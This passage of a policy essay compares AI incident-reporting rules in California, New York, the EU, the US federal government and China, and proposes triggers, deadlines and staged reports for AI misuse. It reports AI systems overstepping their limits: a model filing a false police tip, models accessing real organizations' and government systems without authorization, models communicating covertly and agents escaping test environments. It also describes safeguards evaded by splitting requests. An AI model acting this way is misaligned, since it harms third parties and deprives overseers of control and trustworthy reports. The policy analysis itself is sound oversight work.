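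- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition requires both the amount of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists them as alternatives, which would make the law far broader than it is. If a criminal closely supervises a model while it steals $2 billion, the definition doesn't cover the theft, because it has human oversight. It might cover the same theft if the criminal gave an agent a single instruction and left it unsupervised.

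Suppose a user asks a model for help with a nerve agent. If the model refuses, the developer doesn't have to report the request. If the model gives expert-level help but police find the nerve agent before anyone uses it, the developer still doesn't have to report it, because no harm resulted. If the user releases it and kills 60 people, the developer must report, unless it can show that substantially similar information was publicly available elsewhere.

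If the release kills three people, it is unclear whether the developer must report it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties, so arguably it materializes only when casualties exceed 50. But arguably the risk was always that large, and the three deaths resulted from it. The first reading seems grammatically more natural to me, though a cautious developer would report anyway.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a user who tells a chatbot about a plan to attack a school tomorrow.

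The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require the user's identity, the relevant messages or the method, which police and other developers would need. The Office may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list other developers as recipients.

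The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the law if they ignore it. The maximum is small even for a large developer. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

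This hardly matters for an incident that kills more than 50 people, because investigators will probably discover the model's role whether or not the developer reports it. It matters much more when a model deceives its developer, since outsiders have almost no way to find out. If the chance of exposure is one in a hundred, the expected penalty for not reporting is at most $10,000.

### New York's RAISE Act

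New York's legislature originally passed a broader bill. It covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the New York State Senate text, and listed unauthorized use of a frontier model as one such incident. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but a developer would have had to report evidence of the danger before harm on that scale occurred, so a serious attempt at misuse could have qualified.

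Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with a nearly verbatim copy of California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. The amended version became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026).

The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), has the same four kinds of critical safety incident and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. Developers must report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They have 72 hours to do so, compared with 15 days in California, but the 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original bill. As in California, the penalties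 apply only to large developers.

New York's reporting period also starts earlier. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In California, a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. New York's rule is an improvement for events that qualify, but it makes no difference for fraud or threats of violence, which don't qualify.

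The more promising difference is that New York's office can make rules. It may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could perhaps require yearly totals of serious misuse without a new statute. Developers would probably challenge a rule that went far beyond the incidents in the act. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

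### The European Union

The EU's threshold is much lower. Under the AI Act, an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it results, "directly or indirectly", in one of four harms, which Sidhu and colleagues set out:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
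- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, and the model does not have to act on its own.

Article 55 of the Act applies this definition to the most capable general-purpose models. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, 3% would be roughly $2 billion.

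The Act's phrase "without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must send its first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it must still report without undue delay but has not committed to these deadlines.

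Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report a similar range of harms within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will have little practical effect until they apply. General-purpose chatbots are usually not high-risk, so Article 55 is the provision that matters for most misuse.

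It is unclear whether the European duty covers misuse. Sidhu and colleagues point out that neither the AI Act nor the two state laws define the word "incident" by itself. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write persuasive emails, the chatbot works as designed, so this is not an incident if the word means that something went wrong with the system, but it is if the word means any event in which the system contributed to harm. The phrase "directly or indirectly" favors the broader meaning. So does the Code, whose deadlines run from when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, with no mention of a fault.

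Near misses are clearly outside the duty, because the definition requires harm. The Code does call for serious incident reports to include data on related near misses. A developer that blocked 200 similar requests before one succeeded would therefore disclose the blocked requests, but only after the successful one had caused harm.

### The White House and the federal agencies

Federal incident policy has grown mostly out of models misbehaving rather than people misusing them. In early August 2026, the White House showed companies its framework for overseeing advanced models. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reported that the framework contained no process for reporting incidents publicly and that Congress had passed no law on what counts as an incident or how to report one.

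On October 9, Anthropic told the White House's new Super Intelligence Force that its models had used government and other systems without authorization. The incidents it made public that day included the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It had told the State Department about the visa applications a day earlier. The task force replied in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reprints the statement in full.

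The statement did not define an incident, set a penalty, or name an office to receive the reports. It also cited no statute, so its legal force is doubtful. The task force did refer to a memorandum of understanding with the main developers, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump has called the related accord "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding. Companies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the government, especially as the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delay.

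At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, to build a reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It did not discuss new laws or rules. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

Michael's system could cover much misuse, since many abusers start with a jailbreak. It would miss users who need no jailbreak, such as a fraudster whose individual requests all look innocent. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the task force's demand more narrowly, as a requirement to report "rogue behavior". Because "incident" is not yet defined, a developer can defend either reading.

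On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents, one of which is to notify the government. As Hoefer explains, the agencies created channels for reporting near misses as well as actual incidents, and they ask companies to preserve evidence and analyze root causes. In these respects the guidance is better than either state law. But it covers only control incidents, so it excludes a bank break-in that a criminal told an agent to carry out.

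A footnote in the same guidance quotes a much broader federal definition, which counts a violation, or an imminent threat of a violation, of "acceptable use policies" as a cybersecurity incident. Applied to chatbots, that would cover nearly every account that developers ban, including those banned for tasteless messages. No rule requires developers to report on that basis, and one that did would probably overwhelm the government with trivial cases.

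The findings of NIST's May 2026 workshop cover harm from misuse as well as malfunction, and NIST plans further work on sharing information about incidents. In November the task force also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

The latest federal step is a set of voluntary commitments, and those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) do not include reporting incidents. In early December, six companies agreed with the task force to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

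Federal guidance could still become binding through the states. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the substitute and fails to meet it violates California law. New York has the same arrangement, except that developers must also send the state copies of their federal reports. The agencies' practices would be unlikely to qualify because they leave out weapons misuse, which both states cover. Michael's system might qualify if it covers enough.

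### China and other countries

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, come closest to imposing a general duty to report misuse. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must act against the user (for example, with a warning or suspension), keep records, and report to the authorities. The duty has no minimum level of harm, so it can apply to an attempted fraud or an early stage of planning.

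The Chinese rule's broad trigger also creates risks. Chinese law prohibits a lot of political speech, so the rule can expose critics of the government as well as fraudsters. A country that copied the wording would get a reporting duty as wide as its own criminal law, which even in a liberal democracy includes many minor offenses that few people would want a chatbot company to report.

Elsewhere, most rules are too incomplete to have much force. The survey of twenty middle-power jurisdictions mentioned earlier found only three provisions that state both a reporting period and a penalty. The larger powers' rules have similar gaps.

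| Rule | Time for the first report | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or police and similar authorities | $1 million | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Department of Financial Services, or police and similar authorities | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
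| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| White House statement | "Immediately" | Not specified | None stated | October 9, 2026 |
| China's interim measures | Not specified | Relevant authorities | Suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws | August 15, 2023 |

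### Four events under each set of rules

The next table applies the rules to four events: the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a $25.6 million fraud, a blocked request for help with a weapon, and a threat of violence in a chat. It assumes a large developer that is subject to all the rules. California and New York share a row because their definitions are identical.

| Rule | Espionage campaign | $25.6 million fraud | Blocked weapons request | Threat in a chat |
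|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Almost certainly not: no deaths, and no known loss above $1 billion | No: the loss is too small | No: no harm resulted | No: no harm yet, and none of the three kinds of conduct |
| EU, Article 55 and Code | Probably, within 5 days: a "serious cybersecurity breach" | Unclear: is lost money "serious harm to property"? | No: no harm resulted | Not before someone is hurt |
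| White House statement | Probably: an "incident" involving a model | Unclear: "incident" is undefined | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, for the same reason |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No: the hackers directed the model | No: the fraudsters directed it | No: the user directed it | No: the model took no action |
| China's interim measures | Yes: hacking is illegal | Yes: fraud is illegal | Probably: the attempt may be illegal | Unclear: depends on whether the threat itself is illegal |

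California's reporting duty could arguably cover the espionage campaign. The law counts intangible property, so stolen trade secrets could amount to a large loss. Claude did most of the work, so a lawyer could dispute whether the hackers' supervision was "meaningful". But Anthropic has not published any estimate of the damage, and the duty would apply only if the handful of break-ins counted as a single incident and caused more than $1 billion in total losses.

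In Europe, the reporting duty depends partly on whether the developer signed the Code. The Act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that didn't sign could question whether any of the four listed harms had occurred. A signatory would have to file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Anthropic spent ten days determining the scope of the campaign, so a first report would have been due halfway through.

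Fraud illustrates the effect of the words "single incident" in the California definition. Forty frauds of $25.6 million each would together pass $1 billion, but if 40 separate gangs committed them, they would fall outside the definition even if every gang had used the same weakness in the same model. A regulator would want to know about that weakness.

The Tumbler Ridge attack would not have qualified in California even after it happened. It killed eight people and injured about 25, well below the threshold of more than 50, and a person carried it out without a model's expert-level help on weapons of mass destruction. Under the European definition, the deaths would count if the chats had "indirectly" led to them, which nobody has established. Article 55 also does not specify whether incidents outside the EU count. As the last column of the table shows, none of these laws would clearly have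 required a report in June 2025, when one might have helped.

### The case for narrow triggers, and its limits

Narrow triggers have advantages. A company's lawyers can tell whether more than 50 people have died, but they would struggle to apply a duty to report "serious misuse". SB 53 will put few users in government files, whereas banks' suspicious activity reports name many innocent customers. The burden on developers is also light, and the bill probably would not have become law otherwise, since Newsom vetoed the tougher one.

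Another objection is that it is unfair to fault a law on catastrophes for ignoring ordinary crime. Fraud victims can already go to the police or their bank, and hospitals and banks have their own duties to report security breaches. On this view, the state laws handle catastrophes properly and leave ordinary crime to other laws and institutions.

The rule on catastrophic harm is less useful than it sounds, because an event that kills more than 50 people will be on the news within the hour. The developer's report might usefully add that a model was involved, but the emergency services will already know of the disaster. The rule will therefore do badly, almost by design, if it is judged by how often the recipient hears first from someone else. The rule on deceptive models, which does not concern misuse, does better because only the developer is likely to notice the deception and it has to report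 before anyone is hurt.

The legislature's findings also point to a wider purpose, describing incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after release and to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". A new method of getting weapons advice past a model's safeguards is an emerging risk, but under SB 53 the state would hear about it only after it had contributed to a disaster.

The narrow triggers are also not always clear. Deaths are easy to count, but a developer has to judge whether its model "materially" contributed, whether its help was "expert-level" and whether human oversight was "meaningful". California's law, the first American law on frontier AI, did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, even though an AI system breaking into another company is among the most serious incidents possible without casualties. The provisions on compromised weights and loss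 of control apply only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. Presumably the agents' conduct toward OpenAI did not amount to the kind of deception that must be reported.

The state laws at least provide for published figures. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later, and Article 55 contains no similar requirement. California's first total will probably be zero or close to it. Developers don't have to report AI-assisted fraud or credible threats, so the total would be the same even if they had seen thousands of such frauds and hundreds of such threats that year. Some people will still take it as evidence that serious misuse is rare.

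## Who should report, what should trigger a report, and how fast

Most current laws require a report only after a disaster. Requiring reports earlier could help prevent harm, but requiring them too early would send the police too many false alarms. Drafters can choose among four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | When the duty begins | Would it have covered the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025? | Main weakness |
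|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The developer learns that its model played a part in an injury or loss | No | Too late to prevent that harm |
| Credible attempt | A reviewer concludes that the user seriously intends a grave crime | Under OpenAI's new criteria, but not its old ones | Relies on judgment |
| Suspicion | An automated monitor flags the account | Yes | Most flagged users are innocent |
| Aggregate count | Lesser cases pass a set number, or a reporting period ends | Only as one case in a total | Identifies nobody |

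Harm is fairly easy to recognize, and a program can apply a suspicion trigger automatically, but a credible attempt is much harder to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to report serious cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

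For misuse, a workable definition might require that a trained person has read the conversation and believes the user seriously intends to commit a crime on a short statutory list. The user would not need to have named a target or a date, and OpenAI's revised criteria don't require this either.

### Why suspicion alone floods the recipient

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people engaged in serious misuse. Over a year, its classifier flags 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That is 95 misusers and 9,999 innocent users, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are misusers.

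This classifier is accurate, but innocent users outnumber misusers by almost 10,000 to one, so for half of its alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 10,500.

Human review helps a great deal. Suppose a first reviewer escalates 90% of the real misusers and 2% of the innocent users to a more senior reviewer, who then escalates 90% of the misusers and 10% of the innocent users in that group. Together, the two reviews escalate 81% of the misusers and 0.2% of the innocent users.

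| Stage | Misusers | Innocent users | Share of cases that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alerts | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the first review | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| After the second review | 77 | 20 | 79% |

If the first review takes 15 minutes per alert, it takes about 2,500 hours a year. At $60 an hour, this costs roughly $150,000, which a developer with a million accounts can probably afford. A service with a billion accounts and the same rate of alerts would need about 1,500 full-time reviewers. Reviewers also dismiss the alerts for 18 of the 95 misusers the classifier caught.

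Users lose privacy because employees read the conversations of 9,999 innocent people, 20 of whom still end up in a police file. The developer can hide users' names from the first reviewer, but a user who mentions a school, a job and an ex-husband has more or less revealed who they are. Sidhu and colleagues recommend anonymizing monitoring data unless users have consented to its use, but they also cite research that recovered personal information from supposedly anonymous data.

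The second review may also be less effective than in the table, because both reviewers read the same messages. If one mistakes a thriller writer for a real threat, the other probably will too. If the senior reviewer forwarded half of the cases involving innocent users instead of a tenth, only 43% of the final reports would be right. New evidence, such as a second account or a payment record, would probably improve accuracy more than another opinion on the same chat.

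The accuracy of reports depends heavily on how common the misuse is. If there were 1,000 fraudsters among the million accounts instead of 100, 81% of reports would be right after a single review. If only ten people were planning a killing, 28% would be right after both reviews. Police might still want those reports, since a wasted visit does far less harm than a missed attack. A single standard of proof for all misuse would therefore be a mistake.

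### How early a mandatory report should come

The Frontier Model Forum wants mandatory reports only for precisely defined incidents, tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and that vague definitions lead each company to interpret the rule differently, so nobody can compare their figures. Under its proposal, companies would report near misses and other warning signs through voluntary channels. The Forum also worries that companies would discuss fewer near misses with other developers if doing so triggered a legal duty to report them.

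An advocate of federal reporting proposes a similar division in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, while reporting near misses would be voluntary. The word "threats" could cover a weapons plot that nobody has carried out.

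The false-alert figures support the Forum's case for precision, but not its reliance on voluntary channels. Companies have the least incentive to report near misses because outsiders rarely discover them. The Forum says its voluntary agreement has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, which is encouraging, but it gives no figures.

GovAI proposes making near-miss reports mandatory. In its September 2026 brief, Zaheed Kara observes that the public learned of that year's serious AI incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Hoefer explains that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also assesses reporting systems partly on whether they explicitly cover near misses.

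GovAI was writing mainly about agents that broke out of their test environments, which happens rarely enough for someone to investigate each case. Blocked requests are far more common, and a duty to report every one would again produce too many reports to investigate. The federal guidance on control incidents, quoted by Hoefer, has a narrower test that covers only events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. Applied to misuse, this test would cover a user who got past two safeguards before a third one stopped the answer, but not a teenager who asked about nerve gas and got a refusal.

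Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a trigger that sorts cases in much the same way. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose unacceptable risks, in this proposal only to national security. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in the safety case. If it had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then found the model coaching a user through an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack caused no power cut.

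Ortega defends the early trigger by comparing AI with other dangerous industries. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to notify its regulator because a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although no meltdown threatened. Ortega also argues that a safety case is easier to apply than the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. The developer does much of the analysis in advance, so an employee doesn't have to guess what an attack on a water plant might lead to.

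The proposal handles refusals well. When a model refuses to help with a weapon, the claim that it won't help still stands, so there is nothing to report. But a developer can avoid reports by claiming as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the government review each safety case before release and insist on broad claims. The proposal also leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim.

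A more basic limitation is that Ortega's trigger is based on surprising behavior by models rather than on how dangerous a person is. The Tumbler Ridge account probably did not weaken any claim about national security. Nor does a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write fluent emails, because it is well known that chatbots can do this. The trigger would therefore suit reports to a regulator about safeguards, but police would still need reports of credible attempts.

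The standard report fields from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the circumstances. According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET would require these reports for all incidents and near misses, however minor, which seems far too broad for misuse.

Standard fields would still be useful because they make reports from different companies comparable. But the fields in CSET's summary suit accidents better than crimes, since none of them is for a suspect. The European Commission's template has a similar problem. It includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", but after a fraud, nothing may have gone wrong with the system. A misuse form should also have fields for who the user is, what the user appears to want, which messages support that conclusion, and whether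 a person has reviewed those messages.

### Dividing the duty among companies

A reporting duty should fall on whoever can see the misuse, and several companies may see different parts of it.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it could reasonably have to report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own model | Messages, answers, and the same method across many customers | Credible attempts, and serious misuse that got past its safeguards |
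| Deployer | Customers' names, payments and complaints | Credible attempts by its own customers |
| Cloud provider renting out computers | Who pays, and how much computing they use | Misuse that it learns about, without searching customers' data |
| Developer of a downloadable model | Downloads, tips and public discussion | Known ways of removing the safeguards, and misuse that others bring to its attention |

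Some overlap in reporting duties is useful. Suppose a developer notices 60% of the serious misuse in a deployer's product and the deployer independently notices 50%. If only the developer has to report, authorities hear about 60 of every 100 cases. If both have to, authorities hear about 80 but receive 110 reports, because both report 30 of the cases.

Duplicates can also add information. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the Federal Aviation Administration's database. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

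A shared case number would keep the overlap manageable. The first company to report would receive a number and pass it to the other, which would add what it knows under the same number. A company's duty would end only once it had that number. Otherwise the developer and the deployer may each assume that the other has reported. But if the deployer is itself the suspect, like the studio behind the fake dating apps, the developer should report without telling it.

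Small deployers need a simpler duty. According to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. Many people who build such tools will not have a compliance department. Asking them to report only the threats they notice, through a short online form, would be more realistic than imposing a 72-hour deadline and requiring a root-cause analysis.

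Downloadable models leave the hardest gap to close. Ortega suggests that whoever hosts such a model might report incidents, but leaves the question for later research. This could work if a company runs the model for paying customers and keeps records. The researchers in Anthropic's chikungunya case kept reaching Claude through services that stored no conversations, so those services would have had little to report. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve, and the same rule could apply to hosts.

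If a criminal runs the model at home, there is no host, and people who discover the crime often can't tell which model the criminal used. GovAI asks for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its source. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing a model's output after it leaves the company.

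In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and a channel for the public, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. For downloadable models, the public channel may well matter most. Pensioners fooled by a scam email can't tell which model wrote it, but an investigator with several hundred such emails might be able to.

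### Five dates in every incident

A report should give five separate dates: when the incident happened, when a person or program first detected a sign of it, when staff confirmed it, when the company notified those who needed to know, and when the public found out. A deadline usually limits only the time between confirmation and notification.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a control incident, but its dates illustrate the problem. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip on July 18, 2026, while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published its account two days later. The tip had ended up as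 spam and never reached homicide investigators.

The incident went undetected for 72 days, and notification took another nine. The table applies four common deadlines, each counted from September 28.

| Deadline | Latest date for telling the police | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | September 29 | 73 |
| 72 hours | October 1 | 75 |
| Four business days | October 2 | 76 |
| 15 days | October 13 | 87 |
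| What Anthropic did | October 7 | 81 |

The strictest of these rules would have saved eight of the 81 days. Anthropic gave notice sooner than a 15-day rule would have required. No notification deadline could have removed most of the delay the police complained about.

Another set of incidents at Anthropic shows the same pattern, with much faster notification. On July 23, 2026, the company began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27, three days later, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), so it had gone undetected for about three months. The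 two organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

At OpenAI, the delay came between detection and confirmation. A letter from U.S. Rep. Casar's office cites OpenAI's report that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorization as early as late May. The observation was not escalated as significant. If a deadline starts when "the company" discovers an incident, lawyers can argue about whose knowledge counts. It would be safer to start the deadline when any employee responsible for monitoring has good reason to believe a reportable incident has occurred.

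In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers decided against a referral, so even a one-hour reporting deadline would not have been triggered. A clearer threshold for reporting might have helped. The Philadelphia case called for better monitoring.

A regulator could push developers to detect misuse faster by requiring every report to state when the incident happened and when the company first noticed it, then publishing each developer's typical delay. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers aim to reduce their average time to detection. However, a developer that searches its old records and finds a case from last year will look slower than one that never searched, so regulators should judge delays for new incidents separately from those for old cases found in such searches.

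### What a shorter deadline gains and loses

Ortega chose 24 hours as a compromise. The government may need to contain an attack quickly, but a developer needs time to consult experts and check its safety case. The first notice would contain only a brief account of what happened, its effects, and the developer's response. Other industries have similar deadlines. American laboratories must report within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on how severe the incident is.

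These precedents only partly fit misuse, because a developer has to interpret what a user meant, whereas a laboratory usually knows that a flask has broken. If the 24-hour deadline ran from the classifier's alert, a cautious developer might send the police all 10,094 alerts without reviewing them. If it ran from a reviewer's conclusion, the developer could delay reporting by leaving alerts in a queue.

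The law could instead allow one day to review an alert about possible violence and another day to report a credible threat. In the example with a million accounts, there are about 28 alerts of all kinds a day. First reviews of these would take about seven hours in total, so a small team could keep up.

There seems to be no study of how error rates in AI incident reports change with the deadline. The SEC's four-business-day rule produced shorter and less specific first filings. Anthropic's July disclosure is a more direct example. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so it had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August and identified a fourth incident, from January 2026, about three months before the earliest incident in the July disclosure.

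The early disclosure was still useful because two organizations learned of intrusions they had missed. Waiting also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Anthropic took two months to publish its report on the 2025 espionage campaign, then corrected the number of requests in it the next day.

Each of the four deadlines suits a different amount of knowledge about the incident. After 24 hours, a developer can usually identify an account and describe a threat. After 72 hours, it may have found related accounts. Four business days is only one day longer when no weekend intervenes, but it can stretch to six calendar days when one does, so it is a poor rule for anything dangerous. After 15 days, a developer may understand the scope of a complicated case, as Anthropic did after ten days in the espionage campaign.

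*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines that depend on severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. This is sensible, but urgency matters more than severity. A better rule would require notice within 24 hours whenever somebody could still prevent serious harm, and allow 15 days when the danger has passed. For example, police need to hear today if a fraudster is about to empty one pensioner's account, but they lose little by hearing next week about a completed $50 million fraud if the money is already gone.

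### Reporting in stages

Reporting in stages avoids much of the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. Suppose a reviewer confirms on a Monday that someone is using a developer's model to write scripts for phone scams in which callers pose as a grandchild in trouble. The developer could report the case as follows.

| Stage | Deadline | What the developer reports | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 hours | The user's details, the scripts and the telephone numbers in them. Start date: May (estimated). Losses: unknown. | Police |
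| Update | One week | Eleven more accounts. The fraud began in March, not May. The group also uses another company's model. | Police and the other developer |
| Final analysis | 60 days | The group got past the safeguards by splitting its request into harmless pieces. The developer has added a check for this. Two of the accounts belong to a charity that teaches pensioners to recognize scams. | Regulator, with the correction also going to police |

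Sidhu and colleagues recommend two of the features in this example. Reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, so the recipient does not mistake a guess for a fact. Each case has a number that links its reports, so the recipient does not count one fraud three times.

A developer must also be able to withdraw an accusation, as the charity's case shows. Waiting 60 days would be unfair to the charity's staff, so the developer should send a correction as soon as it discovers a mistake. Police should then have to mark the original entry as mistaken or delete it.

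The developer does not have to explain the cause until the final analysis. This answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection to deadlines that assume a finished investigation. The EU's Code of Practice already uses staged reporting, with updates at least every four weeks. That pace suits a regulator but is too slow for police investigating a suspect.

Staging adds paperwork, however. The 97 reports that remain after both reviews in the earlier example would become 291 documents if each needed all three stages. A developer could close most cases with a one-line update and write a final analysis only if the user had defeated a safeguard or someone had suffered serious harm.

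### Periodic totals for lesser misuse

Many cases are too small for even an alert. Suppose 40,000 people each lose $500 to frauds that used the same model. No single case would justify its own report, but the losses total $20 million. Sidhu and colleagues describe the argument for counting harms that look insignificant in isolation but become severe in aggregate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly suggests periodically reporting incident trends to oversight bodies.

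For each type of misuse, a quarterly report could give the number of accounts the developer flagged, reviewed, confirmed, banned and referred to police. It should also give the number of active accounts and note any change in the classifiers. If confirmed frauds rise from 2,000 to 3,000 while reviews rise from 20,000 to 30,000, the increase may be due to more reviews rather than more fraud.

Totals of this kind don't give the government any user's name, and they take little work to produce once a developer keeps the records. They can't help police find a suspect, and they arrive too late to stop a fast-moving fraud. A count-based trigger would partly fix the delay. For example, a developer that confirmed 500 frauds using the same trick within a quarter would have 15 days to explain the trick to the regulator. The trigger should count uses of the trick across all offenders, because otherwise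 500 fraudsters who each used it once would never trigger a report.

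## Confidentiality and safe harbors

A developer that has to explain how 500 fraudsters got past its safeguards will be more or less candid depending on who can read the explanation. Interviews about data breaches suggest that publicity makes companies take security more seriously, but that fear of lawsuits makes them put less in writing.

*Security-Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2007) quotes findings from University of California, Berkeley researchers who held in-depth discussions with seven corporate security officers. The officers reported that having to notify the public had led their companies to adopt stronger security standards and had given the officers the backing to introduce access controls, audits and encryption. They also learned from other companies' notices. Some circulated news of a breach elsewhere with "lessons learned" attached, and some companies had a "that could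 have been us" moment and fixed similar weaknesses in their own systems.

Seven interviews are too few to show how common this was, and security officers have a reason to like a law that helps them win budget arguments. The effects economists have measured are smaller, such as web server software in California that was 10 to 15 days newer. Still, the interviews reveal a benefit that share prices don't reflect. Disclosure lets companies learn from breaches at other companies that they might not otherwise hear about.

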